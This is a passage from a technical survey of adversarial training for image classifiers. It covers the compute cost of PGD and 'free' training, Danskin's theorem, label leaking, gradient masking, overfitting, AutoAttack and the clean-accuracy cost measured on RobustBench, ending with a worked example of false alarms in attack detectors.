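Each attack step and each weight update needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore calculate that training against K-step PGD takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. FGSM doubles the computation, and ten-step PGD multiplies it by 11. They also cite an earlier project that trained against 30-step attacks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using 128 GPUs and 31 times the usual computation.

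Measured times are close to this rule or below it. Goodwin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 150 epochs (passes over the training data) on two GPUs. Training took 1.2 hours without attacks, 2.9 hours with one-step attacks and 9.1 hours with seven-step attacks. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training on MNIST and found that an epoch with K steps takes about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds. An ordinary epoch takes roughly 5.4 seconds, so each attack step added about half that time, and training with 40 steps took about 20 times as long as ordinary training, rather than 41 times. This may be because an attack step doesn't need the weight gradients. The code published with *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (2022) switches them off while PGD is running.

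With eight GPUs, Goodwin and colleagues cut the seven-step run from 9.1 hours to 3.0, because different GPUs can attack different images at the same time. More GPUs help only up to a point, since the steps on any one image have to run in order, each starting where the last one ended.

Researchers have tried to save computation at almost every point in the loop:

- *Fewer steps.* A single step from a random start costs about as much as FGSM. In Goodwin and colleagues' tests, it gave higher accuracy than seven-step training under small perturbations and lower accuracy under large ones.
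- *Fewer images.* *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only some of the images in each batch, such as those close to the boundary between two classes.
- *Shorter passes.* YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once") saves full backward passes by reusing the gradient at the first layer's output for several attack steps. This is possible because, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the change to the input interacts directly only with the first layer's weights.
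- *No search at all.* Johnson and Rim penalise the network's response along a few sensitive directions, which they compute from the weights and from which hidden units are active. An epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for 40-step PGD. The result matched PGD training for very small perturbations but fell behind for larger ones, and they tested it only on MNIST.

Multi-step attacks take a lot of computation, and nobody seems to have solved this problem. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists it as a major limitation of adversarial training.

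### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' method, "free" training, gets the attack from a backward pass that training already needs. Step 6 of the standard loop computes the weight gradient on x + δ and discards everything else from that pass. Continuing the pass to the input takes little extra computation and gives the direction in which to move δ next. "Free" training uses both gradients, updating the weights to lower the loss and δ to raise it.

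Each pass gives only one attack step, so Shafahi and colleagues train on the same batch m times in a row, and δ takes another step of up to ε each time. To keep the total number of passes unchanged, they divide the number of epochs by m. If ordinary training takes 200 epochs, free training with m = 8 goes through the data 25 times and makes eight updates on every batch each time. The δ from one batch becomes the starting point for the next, but it is probably not much better than noise at first because it was computed for different images.

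The attack is also less exact than PGD. PGD holds the weights fixed while it updates δ to increase the loss, but here the weights change after every step, so each update to δ uses the gradient of a slightly older network.

Repeating batches could harm ordinary learning, so Shafahi and colleagues tried it without any attacks. Even with m = 16, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above the 87.25% of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. They then compared free training with that same network, at ε = 8:

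| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched the robust accuracy of PGD training in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was a little over one percentage point lower.

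Free training matches PGD less closely on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues compared it with two-step PGD on the same network at ε = 4. PGD took 3.46 times as long but was more accurate, with 64.1% versus 60.2% on clean images and 36.3% versus 31.8% under a 100-step attack. A larger network with free training almost closed the gap, but it took 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller one, which removes much of the time saving.

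In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. On a wide residual network, free training reached 80.6% clean accuracy and 44.3% robust accuracy, while ten-step PGD reached 83.3% and 47.2%. Free training is therefore a good choice when computation is scarce, but PGD produces a better network when there is enough computation for the extra passes.

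## When does training on these attacks lower the worst-case loss?

The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues asks for more than a low loss on the attacks that PGD happens to find. For one input x with label y, the trainer wants to lower the worst-case loss

φ(w) = the maximum over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y)

where w stands for all the weights. A low value protects against every attack in the threat model, including attacks that nobody has tried. With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below 0.69 means that the correct label keeps more than half of the probability, whatever change within S the attacker makes.

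In training, however, PGD finds one attack with a high loss, which gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss φ. Updating the weights against that attack lowers φ only if the attack is close to the worst one and the update points in the right direction.

### The gradient at the worst attack

The weight update treats the attack as fixed, so the gradient of φ might seem to need an extra term for how the worst attack changes with the weights. Mądry and colleagues use a theorem that J. M. Danskin published in the 1960s to show that it doesn't. If δ* is the only worst attack, then

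∇φ(w) = ∇L(w, x + δ*, y)

with δ* held fixed on the right-hand side. The extra term vanishes because, after a tiny change in the weights, the attacker gains almost nothing by adjusting an attack that was already the best available. The worst-case update for logistic regression in the previous section was an example: it is the ordinary training step on the attacked input.

The theorem requires the set of allowed changes to be closed and bounded, which it is when each pixel can change by at most ε. The gradient of the loss must also exist for every attack and vary continuously with the weights and the attack. ReLU networks break this condition at the points where a unit switches on or off. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points take up no volume, so training should practically never reach one.

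A more serious gap is that PGD may not find δ*. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply for this reason. Mądry and colleagues argue that an attack at a local maximum is still the worst in some smaller region around it. The theorem holds for that region, so the step makes progress there, but the theorem does not guarantee progress on the rest of S.

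*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a poor attack stops training. A network with one weight, θ = 1, outputs ReLU(θx′) for input x′. The target is 0, and the loss is the squared output. The clean input is 0, and the attacker may choose any x′ from −1 to 1. The worst choice is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its derivative with respect to θ is 2. At x′ = 0, the gradients with respect to the input and the weight are both zero, so an attack that starts from the clean input never moves and the weight never changes. A random start avoids this only half the time, because the ReLU's gradient is zero for every negative x′.

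### When several attacks are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also claimed that a step against any one of several equally damaging attacks lowers φ, as long as the gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023).

Suppose a network has two weights, and attacks A and B both have a loss of 1. The weight gradient is (1, 0) under A and (−2, 1) under B. A step of 0.1 against A changes the weights by (−0.1, 0), which lowers A's loss to 0.9 but raises B's to 1.2. If the losses are linear over these short distances, the options are:

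| Gradient used for a step of 0.1 | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone: (1, 0) | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| B alone: (−2, 1) | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Equal mix: (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 70% A and 30% B: (0.1, 0.3) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A smaller step against A still raises the worst-case loss, though by less, because a step of η raises B's loss to 1 + 2η. The original proof showed that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient, and wrongly concluded that φ falls when they move the opposite way. At a tie, φ has a corner and can rise in both directions.

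The general form of Danskin's theorem covers the case where several attacks tie for the worst. The rate at which φ changes in a given direction is then the highest of the rates at which the loss changes under each of those attacks, so a useful step has to lower the loss under all of them. Latorre and colleagues' method therefore searches for several attacks and combines their gradients, as in the last row of the table. On CIFAR-10, they found that their method raised robustness faster than PGD training early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations using statistics of the batch). PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and they know of no theory that explains why.

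Cevher (2023), one of Latorre's co-authors, concedes in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* that the problem does not seem to matter in practice. One possible reason is that the trainer recomputes the attack before every update. If the trainer in the example always steps against whichever attack is currently worse, starting with A, ten steps lower both losses to 0.9. Seven steps are against A and three against B, the same proportions as in the last row of the table. The worst-case loss rises as high as 1.2 along the way and drops below 1 only at the tenth step.

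Exact ties are probably rare under cross-entropy, but a near tie causes the same problem when steps have a finite size. If B's loss had started at 0.95, the step against A would have raised it to 1.15. Near ties seem common, since Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found many attacks that were far apart but had similar losses. They found this encouraging because it suggests that a single PGD run gets close to the highest loss that any gradient-based attack could reach. They also acknowledged that the experiment can't rule out isolated attacks with much higher losses.

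### A high loss without a wrong answer

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can also miss a change that would make the network wrong. In an example from Cevher, a network with four classes classifies an image of a dog. One allowed change gives the dog a probability of 49% and the cat 51%, so the network is wrong, with a loss of 0.71. Another gives the dog 26% and every other class 24% or 25%, so the network is still right, but the loss is 1.35. The attack would choose the second change. This can't happen with only two classes, because the network is then wrong whenever the correct class's probability is below 50%.

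*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) recommends attacking the margin instead, while the trainer continues to minimise cross-entropy. For each wrong class, the attacker maximises that class's logit minus the correct class's logit, and then keeps the attack with the largest difference. On CIFAR-10 this takes nine searches per image instead of one.

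In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora also change the attacker's loss, flipping it so that the attack's gradient doesn't fade when the network is confidently right. With this change, they prove that the PGD attack converges and bound the number of steps needed for adversarial training to work on two-layer networks of any width. This bound assumes that a linear function can separate the classes, which is far from true of photographs.

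### What PGD training achieved on CIFAR-10

The evidence for larger networks is experimental. Mądry and colleagues trained two residual networks (whose layers add their results to their inputs) on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's. They trained separate versions of each on clean images, on FGSM attacks, and on seven-step PGD attacks with random starts, then tested each version with attacks computed on its own weights. All the attacks used ε = 8.

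| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

During PGD training, the loss on newly computed attacks fell steadily, so the updates worked roughly as Danskin's theorem predicts. The wide network's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 3.5% to 45.8%. Its accuracy was 46.8% under a 30-step attack with a different loss function, so the gain wasn't specific to cross-entropy attacks. The network still misclassified more than half of the images under 20-step PGD, and its accuracy was lower under each stronger version of the attack.

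Width mattered more for PGD training than for ordinary training. On clean images, the narrow network was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the wide one after ordinary training and 7.9 points less accurate after PGD training. Mądry and colleagues explain this with a picture in which a straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through the squares of allowed changes around them. Separating the squares takes a more complicated boundary, which a larger network can represent. Under 20-step PGD, the wide PGD-trained network was only 2.1 points more accurate than the narrow one, so the extra width mostly improved clean accuracy.

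Adversarial training can fail completely when a network has too little capacity. Mądry and colleagues report that small networks trained on PGD attacks ended up predicting the same class for every input, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. This presumably happened on MNIST, because even the narrow CIFAR-10 network did not fail this way. Their smallest MNIST network had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters.

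A network that ignores its input and gives each of ten classes a 10% probability has a loss of 2.30 under every attack. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.30, gradient descent lowers the loss to that value by making the network ignore its input, which leaves the classifier useless. This collapse shows up as clean accuracy near 10%, and the remedy is a larger network or a smaller ε.

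### Label leaking

Both FGSM-trained networks in the table classified FGSM-attacked images better than clean ones. The wide network's accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 90.3% on clean images. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports the same pattern on ImageNet and calls it label leaking. Its FGSM-trained network had an accuracy of 76.6% on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% under FGSM, depending on ε.

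FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and then makes one simple change to the image. The change therefore adds a pattern that carries information about the label, and the network can learn to recognise it. This lowers the training loss without making the network more resistant to attacks that lack the pattern.

To detect leaking, Kurakin and colleagues built a second attack that doesn't use the true label. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified the image correctly under the usual attack but not under the second. On Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed the leaking because there was too little of it to push attacked accuracy above clean accuracy.

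To fix this, Kurakin and colleagues replace the true label with the network's prediction, or push the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With least-likely-class attacks, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones, so it was no longer suspiciously higher on attacked images.

Even without label leaking, one-step training isn't enough. A network trained this way got only 3.0% right under a multi-step version of the same attack at ε = 8, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, without benefit, possibly because their networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded with such training on smaller images, and PGD is now the usual choice. Its attacks vary too much for the network to infer the label from them.

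### Gradient masking

A network can also become hard to attack using gradients, even though successful attacks still exist. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) and Athalye and colleagues (2018) described this problem, called gradient masking or obfuscated gradients, in image classifiers.

Scaling a network's logits can make FGSM fail without any training. In the 10,000-pixel image from the first section, the attack moved the logit from 1.5 to −1.5. If the network's designer multiplies every logit by 100, the clean logit becomes 150. In single precision, the sigmoid of 150 rounds to exactly 1, so the error signal p − t is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. The old attack still works because it now moves the logit to −150. An attacker who knows about the scaling only needs to divide the logits by 100 before computing the gradient.

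Adversarial training can itself cause masking, because the loss on the training attacks falls whether the network resists them or merely makes effective attacks harder to find. Transferred attacks can reveal this masking. Mądry and colleagues' wide FGSM-trained network was 95.1% accurate under FGSM attacks on its own weights, but only 53.7% accurate under FGSM attacks computed on an ordinary network. Full access to the weights should help the attacker, so the network's own gradients must have been misleading. In the previous section's transfer test, the PGD-trained network was less accurate under attacks on its own weights than under transferred attacks, as expected.

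Some checks can miss this weakness. Tramèr and colleagues suggested making a small random change to the image before applying FGSM, so that the attack doesn't depend on the gradient at the clean image. The same FGSM-trained network still had 95.0% accuracy against this attack, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of scaling logits on text classifiers. Their baseline model labelled 89.0% of clean film reviews correctly, and 17.8% under Textfooler, an attack that replaces words. When they rescaled the logits to make the model almost 100% confident in every answer, accuracy under Textfooler rose to 54.4%, even though rescaling didn't change the model's answer to any given text. Most of the attacks they tested use the model's probabilities rather than gradients, and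 after rescaling, these probabilities barely changed from one candidate word to the next.

The same thing happened by accident when Raina and colleagues trained a model with Latorre and colleagues' method for combining several attacks. The model reached 56.5% accuracy under Textfooler and was 99.97% confident on clean reviews. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises the gradients. Adding this step to ordinary training, without any attacks, gave 47.2% accuracy. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when they rescaled the logits to more moderate values before attacking. This is a reason to repeat the check on Latorre and colleagues' image results, though it doesn't show that those gains were illusory.

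Evaluators now try to rule out gradient masking by combining PGD with attacks transferred from other models and attacks that use no gradients. Raina and colleagues want logit rescaling added to the standard tests for text models. Evaluators can also raise ε until the attacker could turn every image grey, and if accuracy then stays above chance, the attack is failing.

### Catastrophic overfitting

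Some FGSM-trained networks are robust for part of the training run and then lose almost all of their robustness. Wong and colleagues (2020) drew attention to this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting. Cevher reports an example on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Test attack | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| FGSM | 10-step PGD | 42.6% | 1.5% |
| 10-step PGD | 10-step PGD | 46.7% | 39.9% |

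Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, was practically the same at both checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), so someone who monitored only that accuracy would not have noticed the collapse.

The network can learn to have a low loss at the one point that FGSM reaches while the loss stays high elsewhere in the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues blame label leaking for the failure of their FGSM-trained networks. But they tested the networks only after training, and the networks may have been robust earlier, so the two problems can be hard to tell apart afterwards.

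A trainer can easily detect the collapse by running a short PGD attack on a few held-out images after each epoch and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. It is harder to prevent the collapse while keeping single-step training. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) recount that Wong and colleagues' remedy, a random start before the FGSM step, seemed to be enough at first, but later work showed that the collapse returns at larger ε. A penalty called GradAlign prevents it by keeping the input gradient similar across the allowed region, but takes a lot of computation. De Jorge and colleagues instead use stronger noise and don't clip the result back to ε, which takes about as much computation as FGSM. Trainers with enough compute use PGD with more steps.

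### Robust overfitting

The third row of the table shows a slower decline that also affects PGD training, which Rice and colleagues (2020) named robust overfitting. Training keeps lowering the worst-case loss on the training images, but after some point the network's accuracy on attacked test images falls. The decline comes from a failure to generalize to new images, not from the attack search.

Clean accuracy gives little warning. In Cevher's figures for PGD training, it fell only from 83.7% to 83.2% between the best and last checkpoints, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 6.8 percentage points. The trainer has to attack a separate set of validation images throughout training. The standard remedy is then to keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on that set, instead of the last one. (Choosing it on the test images would make the final score look too good.)

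Training against the margin attack seems to help too. With ten attack steps in training, accuracy under the same ten-step PGD test was 45.7% at the best checkpoint and 45.4% at the last. This is no better than the best PGD-trained checkpoint, so the benefit over early stopping is mostly convenience. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* finds that adversarial training produces larger and more variable gradients than ordinary training. As a remedy, it proposes an optimiser that limits how much each example contributes to the weight update.

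With very little data, adversarial training can lead to lower robust accuracy than ordinary training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* reports this for visible changes that remove information about the class, such as a black mask over part of an image or motion blur on a bird. For small pixel changes, by contrast, training on the same type and size of attack used in testing typically improves robust accuracy by a wide margin.

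### AutoAttack

Researchers used to choose their own attacks and settings, so a weak test could make a defence look strong. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, has become the standard check for image classifiers with a limit on the size of the change. It runs four attacks without manual tuning:

- PGD with automatic step sizes, using cross-entropy
- the same method with a loss based on differences between logits
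- a search for the nearest point where the label changes
- a random search that needs only the network's outputs

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The logit-based loss addresses the problem with cross-entropy, and the random search can expose gradient masking.

The resulting score is still an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy. In the experiments in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, several attack methods together gave a lower robust accuracy than any one of them alone, because they found different kinds of changes. The paper suggests that there may be infinitely many such kinds, in which case no fixed collection of attacks would be complete. It also warns against relying on a single ε, since the most robust network at one value may not be the most robust at another.

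## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost?

PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, a drop of 7.9 percentage points. The narrow network's clean accuracy fell by 13.3 points.

### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, a comparison should use an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one with the same architecture, training data and training effort. Mądry and colleagues' comparison meets the first two conditions, but many others don't, because papers on robustness usually compare a new robust network only with earlier robust ones.

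Differences in training data can easily affect clean accuracy more than adversarial training does. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained a vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate) on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 77.2% when it was trained only on the real images and 94.4% when nine out of ten training images came from a generative model. Comparing the network trained mostly on generated images with an ordinary network trained only on real ones would make the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training look much smaller than it is.

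Training effort is harder to match. An epoch of seven-step PGD training takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary epoch, so researchers can match the number of epochs or the amount of computation, but not both. Tuning also matters. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers that are ten times the usual width, has published CIFAR-10 accuracies of 94.8% and 96.0%. A one-point gap between a robust network and an ordinary one could therefore come entirely from the choice of baseline.

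Clean accuracy also has to be read together with robust accuracy, because a network with high clean accuracy can have no robustness to attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares several single-step methods on a WideResNet-28-10 at ε = 8. The network trained with plain FGSM had the highest clean accuracy, 84.9%, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% because of catastrophic overfitting. With the stronger-noise method of de Jorge and colleagues, clean accuracy was 74.7% and robust accuracy was 41.7%.

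### The same network at different attack strengths

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same residual network on CIFAR-10 three ways: on clean images, on attacked images, and on batches that were half clean and half attacked. Training on clean images gave 92.2% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at every ε in the table.

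| ε | Clean accuracy, half and half | Clean accuracy, attacked only | Robust accuracy, half and half | Robust accuracy, attacked only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 86.5% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 79.6% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

Training only on attacked images cost 2.6 points at ε = 2, 5.7 at ε = 4 and 12.6 at ε = 8, so over this range the cost roughly doubled each time ε doubled. (The robust accuracies in different rows are not comparable, because each row uses a different attack strength in the test as well.)

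Adding clean images to each batch reduced the drop in clean accuracy but did not eliminate it. At ε = 8, it recovered 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. At ε = 2, it made little difference to either.

### VanillaBench

The broadest comparison is *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which covers all 186 robust models in four tracks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers. The tracks differ in dataset and threat model. Three limit how much an attack can change each pixel (ℓ∞). The fourth limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2) to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

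Bunzel compared published accuracies and did not train any networks. For each robust model, the study takes the clean accuracy from RobustBench and subtracts the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. Where nobody had published that figure, Bunzel used the accuracy of a related architecture instead. The gaps below are in percentage points, and every mean gap shows higher clean accuracy for the ordinary networks.

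| Track | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, direct matches only | Mean gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) | 17.9 |

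The last column combines the accuracy lost to adversarial training with the effects of other differences between models. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%, but its architecture differs from that of most of the robust ones. The matched gaps are more informative, and on CIFAR-10 they are close to the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost.

The smaller gap in the ℓ2 track is consistent with the attacker being weaker there. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

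For CIFAR-100, the direct-match figure of 14.0 points is safer than the headline figure of 17.5. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which is 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would then be 95.34%, exactly what the study gives for the same network, WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so Bunzel seems to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. The direct-match figure avoids this problem but comes from only ten models.

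Proxies make up 94 of the 184 matches, and two models have no match. On CIFAR-10, the proxies probably make the cost look too small. For example, the proxy for the popular WideResNet-70-16 has fewer and narrower layers, so an ordinary network of the full size would probably be somewhat more accurate. Bunzel also does not match training data or effort. Many of the robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic images, and the ImageNet baselines include weights from older training recipes, although better ones exist. These differences also favour the robust networks.

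The averages also include defences that failed. Four of the 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 track have a robust accuracy below 2%. One of them, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean and 1.35% robust accuracy, has the smallest gap among the direct matches in that track, with clean accuracy only 2.18 points below the ordinary ResNet-18's. Removing these four models would barely change the mean, but the smallest gaps are a poor guide to how much clean accuracy a working defence loses.

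Some of the study's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, while the tables give a mean of 87.5%. The tables match RobustBench's numbers, so the captions are probably wrong.

### The most robust networks

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. It comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a processing step to adversarially trained networks. The leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (2020) also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and one such attack reduced the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%.

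In April 2026, RobustBench therefore ranked this model second. The network without the extra step, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, ranked first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' 2018 entry has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-70-16 ranked first, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

Neither list had an entry from after 2024, so they may not include the best current networks. Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer, which is on neither list, reached 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.97% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it reached 82.45% and 44.07%. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but training on attacks may still have lowered it. The transformer trained for 10,000 epochs with synthetic images,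 so the right baseline is the same transformer trained with the same images and no attacks.

Comparing networks with the same architecture gives a better estimate of how much clean accuracy recent methods lose. One adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 2.3 points below that of RobustBench's ordinary version and 3.6 points below that of the one Bunzel uses. Both gaps are well below the 7.9-point average for direct matches, but the true loss may be larger because the robust version had 20 million extra synthetic images.

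The most robust networks on the leaderboard also tend to have high clean accuracy. The ten most robust in the main CIFAR-10 track average 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for the whole track. This is compatible with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that stronger training attacks lowered clean accuracy, because they kept the network and the data fixed. The leading entries combine larger networks with much more data, which can improve both robustness and clean accuracy.

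### When clean accuracy did not fall

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST barely affected clean accuracy when the attacker could make only small changes. With ε = 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, clean accuracy was 99.31% after ordinary training and 99.36% after adversarial training, a difference of five of the 10,000 test images, which is too few to count as an improvement. Robust accuracy rose from 29.5% to 95.1%. At ε = 0.3, clean accuracy fell to 97.37%. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost only 0.4 percentage points at the same ε, so details of training can matter even when the architecture and threat model are the same.

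Small training sets are a clearer exception. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on small numbers of MNIST images, adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training. As they added images, the advantage shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

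Tsipras and colleagues explain the benefit of adversarial training with few examples as data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images. Ordinary training can't find a good classifier from so few examples, and the attacked copies help by showing which changes leave the label the same. This works only if a good ordinary classifier would also have to ignore those changes. They suggest that resistance to small pixel changes may matter less for clean accuracy on photographs than on handwritten digits.

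Most of these cases therefore differ from the rest in the size of the allowed change or the amount of training data. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only slightly when the attacker's changes are small relative to the differences between classes, and it can even raise accuracy when there is too little data for ordinary training to work well. Neither condition fully explains why Goodfellow and colleagues saw clean error fall on MNIST with a fairly large ε of 0.25, but their attack took only one step, and their baseline may have left more room for improvement.

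VanillaBench also contains a few robust models with higher clean accuracy than their matched baselines, by at most 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 track and 0.39 points on ImageNet. In the ℓ2 track, these models are all proxy matches, and every directly matched model is at least 0.84 points below its baseline. The ImageNet case is a direct match, but a better training recipe can make a difference of more than 0.39 points. These models show that the loss in clean accuracy can be small, but they are only weak evidence that it can be avoided entirely.

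### When the cost is worth paying

The cost applies to every clean input, while the benefit applies only to attacked ones. Whether adversarial training raises overall accuracy therefore depends on how common attacks are. For Mądry and colleagues' wide network, PGD training cost 7.9 points on clean images and gained 42.3 points under 20-step PGD. If a share q of all inputs is attacked in this way, the two versions have the same overall accuracy when

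7.9 × (1 − q) = 42.3 × q

which gives q = 0.16. The PGD-trained network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 16% of the inputs are attacks. For the more recent WideResNet-28-10, with 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, the same calculation against RobustBench's ordinary version gives about 3%.

This treats every mistake as equally harmful. An attacker usually chooses the mistake that does the most damage, so adversarial training can be worthwhile even when attacks are much rarer than this. It can be a bad choice if attacks are rare and harmless and mistakes on ordinary inputs do serious harm.

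### False alarms

A language model that performs worse on clean inputs may refuse requests needlessly or leave tasks unfinished. A detector that performs worse on them raises more false alarms, and even a small increase in the false alarm rate matters because clean inputs usually far outnumber attacks.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 clean inputs and 100 attacks in a month, and adversarial training makes it more sensitive. (The numbers are invented.)

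| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 60 | 90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| All alarms | 1,060 | 5,090 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 5.7% | 1.8% |

The detector now finds 50% more attacks, and its accuracy on clean inputs has fallen only from 99.9% to 99.5%. But someone has to review 4,030 more alarms to catch 30 more attacks, or about 134 for each extra attack. That might be worthwhile if a missed attack could shut down a hospital, but not if it only lets through some spam. Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously when more than 98% of them are false.

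To keep the share of real alarms at 5.7%, the false-alarm rate could have risen only to 0.15%. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. With 10,000 attacks instead of 100, and the same detection and false-alarm rates, the share of real alarms would fall from 86% to 64%, which is much more manageable.

Training may raise the scores of attacks and clean inputs together, as in the phishing example, so comparing the detectors at the same threshold can mislead. A fairer test is to raise the trained detector's threshold until its false-alarm rate is back at 0.1%, then count the attacks it still detects. A count of 75 would mean that training made it better at separating attacks from clean inputs, while 55 would mean that training made it worse and that the 90 detections in the table came only from more frequent alarms.

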